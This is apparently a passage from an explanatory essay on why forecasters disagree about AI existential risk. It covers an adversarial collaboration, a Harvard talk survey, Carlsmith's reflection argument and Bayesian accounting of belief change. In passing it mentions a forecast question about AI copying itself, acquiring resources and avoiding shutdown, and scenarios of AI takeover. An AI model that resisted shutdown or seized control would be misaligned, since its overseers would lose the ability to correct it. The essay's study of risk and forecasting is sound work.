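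Measured in percentage points, nearly all the movement seems to have come from the concerned camp. The shifts were more similar in odds, with the sceptics' median rising by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned camp's falling by a factor of 1.33. The camps still ended very far apart. The median concerned participant's odds were about 208 times the median sceptic's, down from about 333 times at the start.

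Even this small movement had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said that governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously than they expected since GPT-4 came out. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing what the project defined as a catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. The project had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the two months of argument contributed.

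### Why they hardly moved

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation. At the end of the project, each camp listed what it thought were the other's three best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other camp had said about itself. But as a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the sceptics left out the concerned camp's argument that survival would itself require many things to go right. That argument is a direct reply to the sceptics' own main argument, so the omission may matter. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there could be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise a view, and that it might take longer to reach.

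The camps also had different standards of evidence. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. One was whether researchers would by then have found a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both camps gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic's wouldn't move at all, because a theoretical solution matters little to someone who never found the theoretical argument for danger convincing.

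The sceptics would respond more to a demonstration. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 1% if METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concluded by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Whether a group would reach that conclusion was one of the best questions anyone found for bringing the camps together, but learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

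Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become much more worried if the typical superforecaster did. The concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three people from a list of five alignment researchers that included Soares said their estimates had halved. The same announcement would have no effect on the median sceptic.

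Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects trust more than conformity. If people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen something important. Reasoning this way is reasonable for an individual, but it could make a group slow to learn. If every superforecaster waits for the typical superforecaster to become worried, none of them will respond to new evidence until somebody assesses it directly.

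It is hard to see how 0.12% and 20% could both be good estimates after eight weeks of sharing arguments. But the figures don't show which camp was being stubborn, because someone who started with a good estimate was right to keep it. A reader of the institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. However, the sceptics' arguments also largely failed to persuade the concerned camp, several of whose members had strong forecasting records.

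Similar results occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Over 80 hours, the sceptics read the other camp's literature, summarised its views and talked to its members every fortnight, and their forecasts barely changed. That is fairly reassuring for someone worried about recruitment. But the organisers had chosen these sceptics partly because they already had well-developed reasons for their forecasts. They had also kept those forecasts through four months of earlier discussion, and they were taking part as members of a sceptical team. A student with no settled opinion who moves to a new city to work with one of the camps is in a very different position.

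### How the forecasts have fared

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, judging by the tournament predictions that can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

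These scores cover the whole tournament, not the 22 people in the collaboration. But the sceptics were drawn from the tournament, and the result counts against one of their arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI progress should now trust the specialists more. On the Olympiad alone, the likelihood ratio favours the specialists by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7.

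This ratio doesn't carry over to the risk of catastrophe. Both camps already expected very capable AI this century, and they disagreed about what such systems would want and whether people could control them. A medal in mathematics is little evidence about either. Across all 38 questions that had been settled, including some on climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. So a newcomer can't yet settle the dispute by adopting the estimate of whoever has the better record. Many more of the questions will be settled in 2030.

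### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers' views appear to be much easier to change than the experienced forecasters' were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard book talk the same questions before and after the event. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that systems trained on human writing may be better able to understand what humans want. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

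About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, assuming nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
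|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern in the other groups is clearer, but it has two very different possible explanations. People who had heard little about AI risk had the most to learn, so good arguments should move them furthest. They were also the least able to spot bad arguments or omissions, so a persuasive but mistaken speaker would also have moved them furthest.

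Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them, and they take this as evidence that people were updating their beliefs. It does suggest that people weren't just giving a different answer. But an explanation can make people more confident because it is good or merely because it is satisfying, so the added confidence doesn't show that the change was warranted. Confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject before, after they spent an hour on questions that experts have argued about for years.

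A survey before and after an event can't separate the event's effect from other influences. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too large. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour with an expert might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The speaker and the moderator analysed the results themselves, and the speaker had a book to promote on the subject.

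The audience was also unusually worried about AI to begin with. Its typical estimate before the event was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

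A better experiment would randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally able sceptic, and question them again a few months later. If each audience moved 12 points towards its own speaker, people were probably adopting the view of whichever speaker they heard. If only one speaker had a lasting effect, he might have had better arguments or been more persuasive for some other reason, so the experiment would need several speakers on each side.

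Until someone runs it, a newcomer who has read these results and plans to go to a similar talk still has some reason to expect her estimate to rise by about 12 points. By the Reflection principle, she should either raise her estimate now or decide in advance to discount some of the increase.

### What pulls people towards each camp

A person who joins either camp will be influenced by things that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. The concerned camp can offer a sense of purpose. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and that people have always found meaning in stories of apocalypse and salvation. The same reader thought superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds, since they could raise their risk estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3% without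 much trouble.

That comparison seems a little too favourable to the superforecasters. People known for sober predictions might well be embarrassed to announce that AI could kill everyone, and their most informative question suggests they pay close attention to what other superforecasters think. Still, few of them have built their careers on the risk being small.

Many people in the concerned camp have built careers on the view that AI risk is large. A researcher who lives on grants for reducing that risk would find it awkward to conclude that it is small. She may also hear little from people who disagree. One of the sceptics complained that the concerned camp spends too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". Peter McCluskey, a participant in the 2022 tournament from the concerned camp, said he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length,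 that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. He wasn't ready to argue with them.

The pressures to conclude that AI is safe are equally strong. An engineer at an AI company may have a high salary, and shares that would lose value if governments slowed the industry down. If she decided that the work was reckless, she would also have to believe that colleagues she likes were endangering the public. A professor might worry about sounding like a crank. People who choose to work on AI may also be less worried about it to begin with, which Kestin and Soares mention as one reason why surveys of AI researchers could understate the danger.

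All these influences would be just as strong if the beliefs they favour were false, so a person should not count them as evidence for or against those beliefs. Someone who is paid to worry about AI, or to build it, may still be right.

An employer's influence on a person's opinions is also easy to exaggerate. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures at least show that building AI for a living doesn't stop people from saying publicly that it might be catastrophic, although describing AI as immensely powerful could also help their companies.

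Knowing someone's interests can help a newcomer decide how much weight to give their opinion. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an engineer would tell her the technology is safe with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.70 if it is dangerous, because reassurance is more comfortable in that job. The engineer's reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of safety. The engineer would warn her with probability 0.30 if the technology is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe, so a warning has a ratio of 6 in favour of danger. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who says that the risk is smaller than she used to think. In both cases, the newcomer should give the most weight to statements that the speaker's own camp would not welcome.

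### Worry that a person can see coming

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, described a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. A company releases a better AI system, people try it, and many who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the system surprised them. But if they had expected AI to improve about this fast, they should have been worried already.

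His own example was a report in which he had estimated a 5% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures implied that if he ever came face to face with such systems, he would put the risk at about 8% (5 divided by 65). When he imagined being in that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he decided that 5% was too low.

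He illustrates the mistake with someone who is 80% sure that a future system will be "scary smart". From a distance, she thinks that a catastrophe would then have a probability of 20%, and otherwise 10%, which gives her an overall estimate of 18%. But if meeting the system would really take her to 50%, and she trusts that reaction, her estimate today should be

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42

Under Reflection, a person can't think it likely that she will become much more worried. Suppose her credence is p, and she thinks there is a chance q that it will one day be x times as large. Her average future credence is then at least q × x × p. Reflection requires that average to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. For example, she can't think it more than 50% likely that her credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever be ten times as high.

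A sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% can therefore give at most a 12% chance that it will ever reach 1%, and at most a 0.6% chance that it will ever reach the concerned camp's median of 20%. The sceptics in the collaboration seem to have stayed within this limit. Their median forecast would have risen tenfold if METR had found those dangerous abilities, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

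The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% thinks it probably won't happen, so she can consistently expect that the evidence will probably reassure her. She could give herself up to an 81% chance of ending up at 1%, provided that she would otherwise become nearly certain of a catastrophe. A gradual fall from 20% to 1% is therefore less surprising, given what the person believed beforehand, than a rise from 1% to 20%. The limit is strict for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who is 99.99% sure can give herself at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

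Carlsmith accepts that a person can sometimes reasonably predict which way her beliefs will change. He borrows an example from Katja Grace. You are drifting down a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You think that risk will probably rise to 10%, when you pass the place where there would have been a sign if there were no waterfall. A sceptic who expects powerful AI to arrive and turn out harmless may similarly become a bit more worried before she becomes less worried. But a jump from 8% to 50% would need another explanation.

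All of this depends on trusting one's later self. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't start worrying now just because she knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. He calls it a judgement call, but he tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he would trust it just as much if it turned out to be less frightened.

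The judgement is harder for somebody who plans to spend a year with the camp that is worried about AI risk. She will see more of the technology and hear more of the arguments, but she will also be surrounded by frightened people. If a member tells her that she will eventually agree and might as well do so now, she should ask what he expects to change her mind. His prediction gives her a reason to change her view now only if he expects new evidence to persuade her, rather than the influence of the people around her.

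### Dividing up a change of belief

Suppose that a newcomer puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, spends a year working with the concerned camp, and ends up at 20%. Her odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. A friend with similar views also starts at 5% but has nothing to do with either camp. He reads the news, in which AI systems keep improving and several behave badly, and ends the year at 9%. His odds have risen by a factor of about 1.9.

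If the friend responded sensibly to public events, those events account for a factor of 1.9 in her case too. The year with the camp has to account for the remaining factor of 2.5 (4.75 ÷ 1.9). She should be able to name the arguments or facts that justify that factor.

Suppose she kept a record and finds two considerations in it. One is an argument about why developers can't easily check a system's goals, which she thinks should multiply her odds by 1.5. The other is an experiment that her friend never heard about, which she thinks should multiply them by 1.3. If the two are independent, together they multiply her odds by 1.95 and, combined with public events, would take her from 5% to about 16%. The last four points of her increase, another factor of 1.3, are so far unexplained. If the experiment only illustrated the argument, she has counted one consideration twice and should be at about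 13%.

The same analysis works for someone going the other way. A researcher who starts at 20% takes a job at an AI company whose staff are mostly sceptical, and a year later he is at 5%. His odds have fallen by a factor of 4.75. Suppose that AI progress slowed that year, safety tests went well, and a similar friend outside the industry went from 20% to 12%. The friend's odds fell by a factor of 1.8, so the researcher needs evidence from his year at the company to justify a further factor of 2.6.

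He has seen from the inside that the company catches and fixes problems before it releases its systems, and he thinks this should halve his odds, which would leave him at about 6.4%. The rest of his fall, from 6.4% to 5%, is a factor of 1.3 in odds, the same as the newcomer's four unexplained percentage points, though it looks trivial beside them. He also entered his shares in the company in the record, which he should not have done.

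His drop is harder to justify if he took the job in the year when the news was bad. Similar outsiders who started at 20% would then have risen to about 32%, while he fell to 5%. What he learned at the company would have to justify odds about 9 times lower than theirs. It might, if he discovered that the alarming news stories were wrong. But he could easily miss how much he has to justify, since he would compare his 5% only with the 20% he started from.

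The friend is only a rough guide in all these cases, and the two parts of the sum can overlap, because someone who has learned an argument may see more in a public event than someone who hasn't. If the newcomer's colleagues had told her in January exactly how an AI system would misbehave, and it did so in June, she would be right to take more from the story than her friend did, but not if they said only afterwards that they had expected it.

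People who never changed their minds can do this calculation too. Suppose a committed sceptic spent the bad year among other sceptics and stayed at 5% throughout, while similar people outside the camps rose to 9%. He needs to name something he learned that offsets the 1.9-fold increase in their odds.
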